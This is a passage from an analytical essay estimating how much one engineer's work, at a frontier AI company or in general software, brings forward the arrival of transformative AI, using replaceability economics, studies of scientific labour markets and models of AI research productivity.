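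Even a small chance that a job leads to frontier work can matter more than the job itself. In the earlier example, the frontier engineer contributed a hundred times as much as the database engineer. If a year of database work raises the database engineer's chance of spending the next year at a frontier company by one percentage point, the expected contribution from that possible move equals that of her year of database work. Only the chance that the job adds should be counted. Someone who joins a database firm because a frontier company turned her down may have been just as likely to move to one from any other job.

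### Competition for staff, chips and money

If frontier companies would like to hire the database engineer, her working elsewhere slows them slightly, and her employer's job offers may force them to pay their own staff more. This competition outweighs the flow of people to the frontier when general work keeps experienced staff who can already do frontier work. For example, a firm that keeps a distinguished compiler engineer for twenty years probably slows frontier AI. The flow of people matters more when general work mostly trains beginners who would not otherwise have qualified, as at a firm that hires graduates and loses many of them to frontier companies after three years.

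Whether general work's demand for chips and electricity slows or speeds up frontier AI depends on timing. Suppose application firms order another 100 AI chips when factories are nearly full, and makers can add only 20 to this year's output, leaving other buyers with 80 fewer. If frontier developers would have bought 60 per cent of those 80, they lose 48 chips this year. The larger orders may lead makers to build another factory, but that takes years, as do new power stations and grid connections. Competition for supply therefore outweighs the growth of the market when supply is tight and transformative AI arrives before the new capacity. Market growth has the larger effect if there is spare capacity or transformative AI is a long way off.

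The room to make more AI chips in existing factories may be shrinking. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that machine learning chips took about 15 per cent of the capacity of chip factories. Two doublings would bring that to 60 per cent, and a third doubling would require new factories. The post expected growth in compute to slow by about 2029, for lack of either factories or investment. If so, making chips for office file servers will increasingly leave less factory capacity for frontier data centres, and vice versa.

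Some general work competes with frontier AI for factory space, memory and electricity, but not for these chips. An ordinary database, for example, runs mostly on conventional processors, which are little use for training large models.

Investors' money is harder to trace. A pension fund that buys shares in a database firm has less to invest in OpenAI, but it might otherwise have bought government bonds. Competition for investment outweighs the revenue that general work brings to frontier developers when investors would otherwise have backed those developers and the firm they chose buys little from them. This competition matters more when frontier developers are short of funds than when they are turning investors away. An application start-up is a weak competitor for investment because it passes some of the money on to frontier developers. If it raises $100 million and spends $40 million on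 rented models, only $60 million has gone elsewhere, and a successful product may attract further investment to the developer.

Shared tools and published data aren't used up when a frontier company downloads them. The only resource they take is the time of the people who made them.

### Why a gain at one stage may shrink

Suppose a frontier team spends 10 days writing the code for an experiment and then 30 days waiting for a model to train. A tool that doubles the team's coding speed saves 5 of the 40 days, and even one that writes the code instantly saves only 10, because the team still has to wait for the model to train. Any step between general work and a better model can limit the benefit of speeding up the other steps in the same way.

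Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this kind of loss in ordinary software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and identified when each started using an AI coding tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how much each developer's output changed from its earlier level.

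The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent writes and edits code itself while the developer watches. A commit is a bundle of related changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
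| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The three generations of tools, including agents that work alone for long periods, together increased commits by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and programmers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, raised commits by about 23 per cent, well below the figure for agents. The estimates for releases are less reliable than those for commits, because most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption and were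 therefore excluded from that comparison.

To explain the pattern, they model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces this many times as much:

gain = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the elasticity of a stage's output with respect to its input from the previous stage, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. If σ is zero, the input can't replace effort at all. If σ is above one, abundant code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. The autocomplete figures fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

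With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59 per cent, since 0.25^(−1/3) is about 1.59. Feeding that gain into the formula again gives 32 per cent for the stage after, and the gain falls to about 9 per cent by the fifth stage, releases. The model is very simple, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. It holds human effort fixed at every later stage, but a real developer who writes code faster could spend the saved time reviewing it. Agents also do better than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code alone, probably because they help with the later stages too.

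More is lost between release and use. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together still received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Either the additional apps were poor or users had no time to find them.

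Few of these developers work at frontier companies, so the percentages don't carry over directly to frontier research. They are still evidence that AI coding tools need not speed up frontier work in proportion, even if they nearly triple the activity of programmers everywhere. The additional code would first have to become a finished tool, and frontier researchers would then have to adopt it. In the model, gains that enter at a later stage shrink less. By the same reasoning, a tool that shortens the large training run itself should help more than one that lets researchers type faster.

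### Which routes matter most for each kind of work

For each kind of work, the table uses the five-part scale to rank the routes that speed up frontier AI, and it names the strongest route that slows it down. "Tools" includes published methods.

| Kind of work | Accelerating routes, strongest first | Strongest slowing route | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data processing | People, tools, demand, chips, data | Staff | Judgement |
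| Applications of existing models | Demand, people, chips, tools, data | Chips and electricity | Judgement |
| General machine learning tools | Tools, people, data, chips, demand | Staff | Judgement |
| Frontier inputs | Chips, data, tools, people, demand | Staff | Measurement for chips above data; judgement for the rest |
| Frontier research and engineering | Data, tools, demand, people, chips | Staff, when rival developers compete for them | Measurement for data above tools; judgement for the rest |

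Chips rank above data among frontier inputs because scaling accounts for the whole rise in scores in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* However, that analysis covers past models and doesn't measure what one more chip or dataset would add. Data ranks above tools for frontier research because of Patel and Han's experiment. That ranking is weaker than it looks because they used small models and left out most of the tools that make very large training runs possible.

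For ordinary data processing, the movement of people to frontier companies ranks first because those companies use so little of the work's output. For a database engineer who is certain never to work at one, tools would rank first. For applications, demand ranks first because payment for using models is the only contribution every application company makes to a frontier developer. That ranking could also change, since a coding assistant that frontier researchers use all day might contribute more through their use of it than through its maker's payments.

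## What would have happened without the person or firm

A programmer who takes a job that speeds up AI can say that someone else would have done it anyway. If she is right, her net share is zero, and it doesn't matter how much the work contributes to the frontier. Her claim depends on three premises about hiring:

1. If she turns the job down, the employer will fill it.
2. The replacement will do the work about as well as she would.
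3. If she takes the job, the person she beats to it won't advance frontier AI somewhere else.

If any of these is false, her choice probably changes the date of transformative AI at least slightly. Even if all are true, she can conclude that the job is acceptable only by adding the moral premise that harm which would have happened anyway doesn't count against her. Many people reject that premise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a hitman about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for someone else to shoot the victim just before he does.

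Replaceability was one of the key ideas 80,000 Hours presented when it started, but by 2015 the organisation thought people were taking it too far. The argument shows that a worker's counterfactual effect is smaller than her contribution, but not how much smaller, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but calls replaceability "highly suspect". In a comment on Kuhn's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that the organisation had never claimed that a harmful career has no net direct effect. In a 2015 article, though, 80,000 Hours apologises and concedes that in its early days it sometimes suggested that direct effects were typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

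The argument depends on whether we are asking if another person would fill the job, another firm would build the product, or another team would soon find the idea. The database engineer's employer might replace her within a month even if no rival could match its database for years. If she discovers a new way to search data, how soon someone else would discover it depends on how many people are looking, not on how easily her employer could fill her post.

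### What one more worker adds

Suppose 100,000 people work as database engineers and one more joins them. Employers already had as many as they wanted at current pay, so pay has to fall slightly before they hire another. When it falls, employers create some new jobs, and some engineers leave for other work. On average, then, the newcomer fills part of a new job and part of one that somebody left.

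The size of each part depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, *D*, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by one per cent. The supply elasticity, *S*, is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by one per cent. Both are positive here, and neither is the elasticity of research speed from Gan's model. If there are *N* workers and pay falls by *x* per cent, then:

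new jobs = *N* × *D* × *x*/100

departures = *N* × *S* × *x*/100

New jobs and departures together must make room for exactly one person. The net share is the new jobs as a fraction of that total, and *N* and *x* cancel:

net share = *D* ÷ (*D* + *S*)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, the net share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Pay falls by about 0.00067 per cent, or one dollar a year on a salary of $150,000. Employers then create a third of a job, and two-thirds of an engineer leaves.

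80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* treats the fraction of a job that one newcomer adds as an expected value. Most firms ignore small changes in pay until the changes add up to enough to be worth acting on, so a single newcomer usually changes nothing but occasionally causes a firm to hire. If 1,000 newcomers would lead to 333 new jobs, one newcomer leads to a third of a job on average.

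The extreme cases follow from the same formula:

| Case | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of posts is fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The example above | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Employers and workers respond equally | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Employers hire everyone available at the current pay | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Training places for doctors and barristers in Britain are close to the fixed case, because one more applicant changes who gets a place but not how many places there are. On the supply side, the net share approaches zero if workers leave at the slightest cut in pay, and it is one if nobody ever leaves.

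Few job seekers will find a study measuring these elasticities for their market, so 80,000 Hours reasons from how easily workers can switch to other jobs. Bankers and consultants can do many other jobs, so their share is probably below a half. Charity workers often care a lot about working for a charity and accept lower pay, so theirs is probably between a half and one. Database engineers seem more like consultants. Frontier researchers may be more like charity workers if they believe in their company's mission, though they could also earn a great deal elsewhere.

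Careful estimates of supply elasticity can differ widely. One study of nurses put the elasticity for a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, those figures give net shares from 0.12 to 0.83. Neither study's figures apply to software, because they describe supply to a single hospital rather than to an occupation, and nurses can change hospitals more easily than professions. But the wide range is a reason to treat one third as only an example.

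### The replacement's skill and next job

The formula treats all workers as equally good. If the people whom the newcomer displaces would have produced *r* times as much as she does, and *j* is the share from the formula, then:

net share = 1 − (1 − *j*) × *r*

With *j* at one third and *r* at 0.8, the net share rises from 0.33 to 0.47. If the number of posts is fixed and the displaced candidate would have been 20 per cent better, the net share is −0.2, outside the usual range of 0 to 1. A negative share means that an engineer who takes a post at a frontier company slows that company down, because a better engineer would otherwise have filled it.

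Employers try to choose the best candidate. 80,000 Hours argues that hiring rounds are imperfect, but that an offer is still a reason to believe the person who gets it would do better work than the next in line. Someone who thinks the work is harmful should count that difference against taking the job, and the argument that she would be replaced anyway gets weaker the better she is at the work.

Displaced people take other jobs, and this matters far more for general work than for frontier work. If the frontier engineer displaces someone into a database job, that person contributes about a hundredth as much to the frontier as they would have. But suppose the database engineer displaces two-thirds of a person on average, and one displaced person in a hundred goes to a frontier company. In the earlier example, a frontier engineer contributed 100 times as much as a database engineer, and 0.3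 of that remained after others adjusted. The people she displaces therefore add an expected 2/3 × 1/100 × 100 × 0.3, or 0.2 of a database engineer's contribution. This raises the database engineer's net share from 0.33 to 0.53.

If one displaced person in ten went to a frontier company, that would add 2, six times the effect of the job itself. One in ten would be a surprisingly large fraction, since most people who can't find a database job at the pay they want will look for another ordinary software job. The calculation also leaves out what the newcomer would have done instead, which might have been frontier work.

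### Rare skills and founders

The formula works best for jobs that many people can do and many employers offer. It assumes that workers are about equally skilled and that pay adjusts until employers have all the staff they want. Both assumptions may fail for jobs that need rare skills. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Jane Street, a trading firm, which both seem to have had trouble finding enough people who met their standards. If such an employer will hire anyone good enough, each new recruit increases its staff by nearly one person.

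The formula could give almost the opposite answer for these employers. A firm that can't do without its specialists keeps about the same number even if their pay changes, so its demand elasticity is low and the formula gives a share near zero. But the low elasticity doesn't measure the vacancies the firm already has and can't fill.

It is hard to estimate how much difference one person's refusal makes to a frontier company. So many people apply that it may make none, but 80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. Talent can be short despite many applicants if few of them are good enough. However, a company that is short of chips may have little use for more researchers, even excellent ones. An applicant can learn something by asking what the company would do if it couldn't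 hire her. If the hiring manager says the post has been empty for eight months, her net share is probably high.

Founders don't compete with other applicants for their jobs. If the founders of Anysphere had never started the company, no one would have been hired in their place. Another firm might still have built a similar coding assistant, so the founders' effect depends on when it would have done so and how good its product would have been.

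### How long the world would have waited

Suppose a start-up releases a tool that saves frontier developers compute for five years, until new chips make it obsolete. If a rival would have released an equally good tool six months later, the start-up's net share is six months out of five years, or 10 per cent. More generally, for an equally good substitute that would have arrived while the original was still useful:

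net share = wait ÷ useful life

If the rival's tool would have saved only half as much compute, the start-up also accounts for half the saving over the remaining four and a half years, and its net share rises to 55 per cent. The quality of the substitute can therefore matter more than the wait for it. Someone who buys shares in the start-up also has to ask whether other investors would have provided the money.

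The wait ends when frontier developers would have begun to use the substitute, which may be long after somebody thinks of it. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture reports that it took a few years to become known beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. AI companies began training models to do it only after that.

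Looking at a firm's current rivals can also easily lead us to overestimate the wait. Other programmers may have seen the start-up's tool and dropped similar projects that they would otherwise have continued. So a firm with no competitors may have been fairly easy to replace when it started, even if its customers would struggle to replace it today.

### Evidence from inventors, mathematicians and biologists

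The best-known evidence that ideas are replaceable is a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time, which the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) published in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any single inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases. In its examples, separate chemists liquefied oxygen within about a month of each other, while one mathematician invented logarithms three years before the two who usually get the credit. In most of the 148 cases, the independent discoveries came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

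A discoverer's net share can vary widely within a decade. If an idea is useful for five years, the net share is less than 2 per cent when the wait would have been one month, and 100 per cent when it would have been six years. The list also contains only inventions that had more than one inventor, so it can't show what fraction of all inventions had just one. Kelly (2010) says that the psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed the catalogue and found inventors to be more or less interchangeable, but a new analysis of the same list can't supply the inventions that had only one inventor. The list also errs in the other direction, because people who are a year from making an invention usually stop once someone else's version becomes public, and so are not counted.

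AI researchers read the same papers, use the same tools and often work on the same problems, so many of them tend to have what they need for a new idea at the same time. If one team hadn't found an idea that many teams wanted, the delay before another found it would probably have been closer to months than to a decade. This is an inference from how the field works. Ogburn and Thomas's data can't confirm it because they predate computers.

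The evidence on people is stronger, because political events and deaths sometimes add or remove researchers for reasons largely unrelated to the state of their field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) summarises research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran on how this affected American mathematicians.

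Borjas and Doran used careers before 1992 to estimate how much American mathematicians typically published at each age. They then followed those whose research overlapped most with the Soviets'. After 1992 these Americans published far less than expected from their earlier careers. They changed institutions more often, sometimes for worse ones, and many stopped publishing relatively early. The émigrés' work largely made up for the decline, and the total output of mathematicians in America did not rise substantially.

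This is close to the formula's result for a fixed number of posts. NBER attributes the finding to competition for a "relatively fixed number of research jobs" and for space in journals. Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that some of the Americans also moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. A researcher who loses out in one area may therefore carry on in a neighbouring one, which in AI could also be frontier work.

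The result applies best to AI research in universities, which have few permanent posts, and poorly to companies that create posts as fast as they find people to fill them. But if a frontier company has only enough chips for a limited number of experiments, a new researcher competes with colleagues for chips much as the émigrés competed with Americans for posts, and the company's output may rise very little however many people it hires.

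Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how research subfields changed after a leading scientist died. From nearly 13,000 leading American life scientists, they picked out 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They matched 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been working with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived, and compared the number of papers published in each group before and after the deaths.

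Relative to the comparison group, the dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers before the deaths, so the rise outweighed the fall. The total rose by about 5 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero. Five years after a death, the extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for those that collaborators no longer wrote.

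This result doesn't show that these scientists had a net share of zero. Azoulay and colleagues left the scientists' own papers out of the count, so a field could recover by their measure and still lack whatever the scientist would have published. The newcomers also did different work, since they mostly came from other fields and drew on a different body of research, and they were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have kept them out until that scientist died. So losing a leading researcher can change the direction of a field without shrinking it, and some leaders may even hold their fields back.

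Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few very large teams. Frontier AI resembles particle physics in this respect. An outsider needs thousands of chips to try a new approach to training the largest models, whereas one in cell biology needs a laboratory and a grant. The study is a better guide to research on small models and general methods, which outsiders can more easily afford.

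### Conjecture's objection

In a dispute about whether AI companies would have developed training on human feedback anyway, Paul Christiano argued that more people have reason to develop a method as it becomes more important. Conjecture replied that other people may soon do the same work, but that this doesn't make speeding it up harmless.

Conjecture argues, in part, that it may take longer than it seems for someone else to do the same work. Competition speeds up useful work only when many informed people are attempting it. In early 2023 few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they had felt little commercial pressure. An idea that looks obvious to one researcher may not have occurred to anyone else. This argument was a good one for the years before ChatGPT, but it applies less to frontier work now that technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year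 and several teams pursue most promising ideas. It still applies to problems that few people work on.

Conjecture also argues that small early gains have large later effects because progress builds on itself. It illustrates this with a graph in which a small early gain grows into a wide gap in capability. If progress is exponential, the capability gap does widen, since each day brings a larger improvement than the day before, but the lead in time does not have to grow with it. Suppose a tool makes frontier research 1 per cent faster and arrives 100 days before a substitute would have. Researchers do 101 days' worth of work in those 100 days, so they are one day ahead when the substitute would have appeared, and they stay one day ahead if nothing else changes.

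Conjecture is therefore right that a substitute arriving soon doesn't cancel the effect of a tool that speeds up research. But the date shift may be small. It could grow beyond a day if the early result drew in money and researchers who would otherwise have come much later, as ChatGPT did. It could shrink if later progress had to wait for data centres that would be ready on the same date either way. If a trick improves one chatbot's answers but doesn't help anyone do research, its effect on capability ends when the substitute appears.

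The remaining part of the objection is that if every safety researcher thought this way, their small accelerations would add up. How far this is true depends on how many replacements there are. Suppose a frontier company has 100 posts and 300 equally good applicants. Up to 200 of them can withdraw without affecting the company, but each further withdrawal leaves a post empty. If 250 applicants each reason that someone else would take the job, each is right as long as the others stay, but if all 250 withdrew, 50 posts would be empty. An applicant who doesn't know how many others will withdraw should allow for some chance that her own withdrawal would leave a post empty.

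Christiano expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of total progress because they are few, they aren't trying to speed things up, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on a problem. This suggests that their contribution is small, but it doesn't show that others would replace it, so it doesn't refute Conjecture's claim about replacement.

### Whether general firms are easier to replace

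The database engineer is probably easier to replace than the frontier engineer. Many people have her skills or could learn them, and many who already do such work could leave for other software jobs. The frontier engineer's share is likely higher as long as her employer has vacancies it can't fill and enough chips for new staff to use.

The difference is less clear for firms. Most databases and data pipelines have several close rivals, and customers would have bought one of those if the firm had never existed. A few general tools have no good substitute. Frontier companies are far fewer, but they compete for the same researchers and chips, so if one had never existed, much of its staff and computing power would probably have gone to the others. A company's absence would have made more difference if it did something its rivals would not have tried for years, but it is hard to tell which companies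 did, even afterwards.

Frontier teams may well be more replaceable as a source of ideas than people doing general information-processing work. Many capable people are looking for ways to make large training runs cheaper because the savings are worth so much, while the engineer with the wristband may be the only person working on her method. If it does carry over to large models, frontier developers might have waited years for it without her. The chance of this is small, but her net share would then be close to one.

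Suppose, as a guess, that the net share is 0.2 for the database engineer and 0.6 for the frontier engineer, instead of 0.3 for both. The database engineer's effect falls from nine seconds to about six, the frontier engineer's rises from 16 minutes to about 32, and the ratio between them rises from 100 to 300. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about their contributions. Replaceability could reduce the database engineer's effect to almost nothing only if her net share were close to zero. That would require either a nearly fixed number of database jobs or engineers so ready to leave that even a tiny pay cut drove one of them out. In either case, the people she displaced would also have to stay away from frontier companies.

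## Calculating how much sooner advanced AI arrives

An engineer's net share, in minutes or seconds, depends on how many people already do such work, how strongly frontier progress responds to them, how long she stays, and how fast progress is moving when transformative AI arrives.

### The formula

Suppose *N* people do a kind of work and one more joins them. If her net share is *s*, the pool grows by *s* people, or by the fraction *s* ÷ *N*. If *ε* is the elasticity of frontier progress to this pool, the pace of progress rises by the fraction *ε* × *s* ÷ *N*. After *T* years, the frontier is ahead by *ε* × *s* ÷ *N* × *T* years' worth of progress.

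That lead still has to become a date. Let *v* be the pace of progress while she works and *w* the pace when transformative AI arrives. Without her, developers would have had to cover the missing ground at pace *w*, so the time she saves is:

date shift = *s* × *ε* ÷ *N* × *T* × (*v* ÷ *w*)

The date shift equals the net share times the elasticity of frontier progress to the pool of work, divided by the pool's size, then multiplied by the time worked and by the ratio of the pace of progress during that time to the pace when advanced AI arrives.

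The elasticity and the pool size must describe the same group of people. For a frontier researcher, that means the people who improve the most capable models. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, puts the workforce of each major American laboratory in the single-digit thousands, so 10,000 is a reasonable round figure for the pool. The pool for general work is harder to count because it could include almost anyone who writes software. The time worked includes only years before transformative AI arrives.

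The ratio of paces, *v* ÷ *w*, is the least intuitive factor. Suppose an engineer's work puts the frontier ahead by ten minutes' worth of progress. If developers later buy enough chips to double the pace of progress, they would have needed only five minutes to make the same progress without her. Her work therefore makes advanced AI arrive five minutes sooner, and the ratio is one half.

The result is different if the pace doubles because of feedback, meaning that better models help to build their successors. A frontier that is slightly ahead has slightly better models throughout, so its lead in capability doubles along with the pace. Covering twice the ground at twice the speed takes the full ten minutes. The last factor therefore becomes *k* × *v* ÷ *w*, where *k* is how many times larger the lead has become by the time of arrival. If feedback causes all the acceleration, *k* cancels the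 change in pace and the last factor is one. The factor can exceed one if, for example, a shortage of chips holds back the pace while the lead keeps growing.

But *k* can also be less than one. If the engineer finds an easy improvement, her colleagues must look for a harder one next. In a world without her, someone can still find the easy one, so that world partly catches up and her lead shrinks, even if the pace never changes.

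### An example with assumed figures

Every input in this table is an assumption. The two engineers have the same net share and work for the same five years. Progress is as fast when advanced AI arrives as it is now, with no feedback.

| | Frontier engineer | General engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Net share, *s* | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Elasticity of frontier progress to the pool, *ε* | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| People in the pool, *N* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
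| Time worked, *T* | 5 years | 5 years |
| Pace then ÷ pace at arrival | 1 | 1 |
| Date shift | about 26 minutes sooner | about 2.6 seconds sooner |

For the frontier engineer, 1/3 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000 × 5 years is 0.00005 years, or about 26 minutes. That is about five minutes for each year she works, compared with 16 minutes in the earlier example. The earlier figure was higher mainly because that calculation effectively used an elasticity of one.

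The frontier engineer's effect is 600 times the general engineer's, so 10,000 more general engineers would speed up the frontier about as much as 17 more frontier engineers. If that seems implausible, the general elasticity is the input to change, because it has the least evidence behind it. It represents everything general work gives frontier companies, minus what it takes from them. If general work takes more than it gives, the elasticity is negative and the general engineer delays transformative AI.

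### Which inputs drive the ratio

Each row below changes the example in one respect and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Frontier | General | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 600 |
| Both work for ten years | 53 minutes | 5.3 seconds | 600 |
| More chips double the pace by arrival | 13 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 600 |
| Net share of 0.6 for frontier, 0.2 for general | 47 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 1,800 |
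| Frontier elasticity of 0.15 | 13 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 300 |
| Frontier elasticity of 0.6 | 53 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 1,200 |
| Frontier pool of 30,000 | 8.8 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 200 |
| General elasticity of 0.2 | 26 minutes | 10.5 seconds | 150 |
| General elasticity of 0.005 | 26 minutes | 0.26 seconds | 6,000 |
| General pool of 10 million | 26 minutes | 0.26 seconds | 6,000 |

Time worked and the pace of progress affect both engineers equally, so they cancel out of the ratio. The frontier inputs and the net shares each change the ratio by a factor of two or three. The general elasticity and the general pool can change it by a factor of ten, and no measurement rules out values that would do this.

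The size of the general pool depends partly on how we define it. If someone widens it from one million people to ten million by adding nine million whose work never reaches a frontier company, the elasticity stays at 0.05, because one per cent more of everybody still includes one per cent more of the original million. But the formula now divides by ten million, so the effect of the average member falls to a tenth of what it was.

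An engineer who knows more about her own work should therefore use a narrower pool of workers. Suppose 2,000 people maintain the libraries that frontier companies use for training, and one per cent more of this work would speed up frontier AI progress by 0.02 per cent. With the other inputs unchanged, five years of one maintainer's work would bring transformative AI about nine minutes closer. That is a third of the frontier engineer's effect and 200 times the average general engineer's.

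### When a general tool outweighs years of frontier work

One successful tool can reverse the order. Suppose a programmer outside the frontier companies publishes a tool that raises the output of every frontier researcher by one per cent, and an equally good substitute would have appeared a year later. A one per cent gain is worth about 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. With a frontier elasticity of 0.3, progress runs 0.3 per cent faster for a year:

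0.3 × 0.01 × 1 year = 0.003 years, or about 1.1 days

The wait for the substitute already accounts for replaceability, so there is no further net share to apply. The tool has 60 times the effect of the frontier engineer's five years. Even if six people built it together, each had ten times her effect.

The result depends on nearly all frontier researchers using the tool. If only one in ten adopts it, the shift is about two and a half hours. Few programmers make such a tool. A general engineer would need a 1-in-60 chance of making one over five years for her expected effect to match the frontier engineer's.

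These rare successes are no reason to raise the estimate for every general engineer, because the elasticity of 0.05 is an average that should already include them. They matter to an engineer who can see that her own project is unusual. The frontier engineer may also be more likely to invent such a tool, since she can see what slows her colleagues down.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The frontier elasticity of 0.3 comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a model of what happens after AI takes over AI research. They define software broadly, as every source of progress other than more compute, including better data. In their model, the pace of software progress is proportional to:

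(labour^α × compute^(1 − α))^λ ÷ software^β

Here α is the share of research effort that comes from people's thinking, as opposed to compute for experiments, and Davidson and Houlden assume it is 0.5. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.6, allows for duplicated effort, as when two teams unknowingly test the same idea. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, the elasticity of the pace of software progress with respect to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers would then make software progress only 23 per cent faster. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for this elasticity, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 11 to 52 per cent faster.

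They know of no good evidence for the value of λ. There are at least two competing estimates of α. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity, since the company could otherwise gain by moving money between chips and staff. An estimate for OpenAI puts labour's share of research effort at 0.67. With λ at 0.6, these values of α imply an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.4. So 0.3 is a sensible middle value, but an error in λ would shift the whole range.

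The elasticity also covers only software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the other half. If extra researchers don't increase compute, the elasticity of overall progress is 0.15, and the frontier engineer's 26 minutes become 13.

Making existing researchers faster leads to less duplicated work than hiring more of them. In the model, software progress becomes 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3) if a company has 30 times as many researchers, but 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5) if the same researchers each think 30 times as fast. By this reasoning, a tool that makes every researcher one per cent faster should have an elasticity of 0.5 for software, which raises the estimate from 1.1 days to 1.8.

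The exponent β, about 0.25 in their median case, makes progress slow down as software improves and good ideas become harder to find. AI that does research could overcome this effect if software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 doublings for image recognition. They raise it to 2.8 and then to 4 because better training methods also make models more capable, then lower it to 3, 1.7 and finally 1.2 to account for scarcer compute and for returns that worsen with time. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress might or might not keep accelerating, and they call the whole model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation".

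The nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest described earlier, gives an idea of how much one person can do when few people compete and experiments are cheap. Its 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each one per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

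At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would make 125 such gains and more than triple the speed of training. Progress across all language models is also commonly estimated at about a tripling each year, but that takes the work of thousands of people. The comparison overstates the contestants' own contribution, because they could borrow ideas from that much larger field. Still, it suggests that an engineer's effect depends heavily on how many others are doing the same work and how much an experiment costs.

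### Compute as a limit on research

AI companies use most of their development compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's development compute went on final training runs in 2024. If experiments are already waiting for chips, adding another researcher may only make the wait longer.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

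| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in about 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3 times at first, then 5 to 10 |

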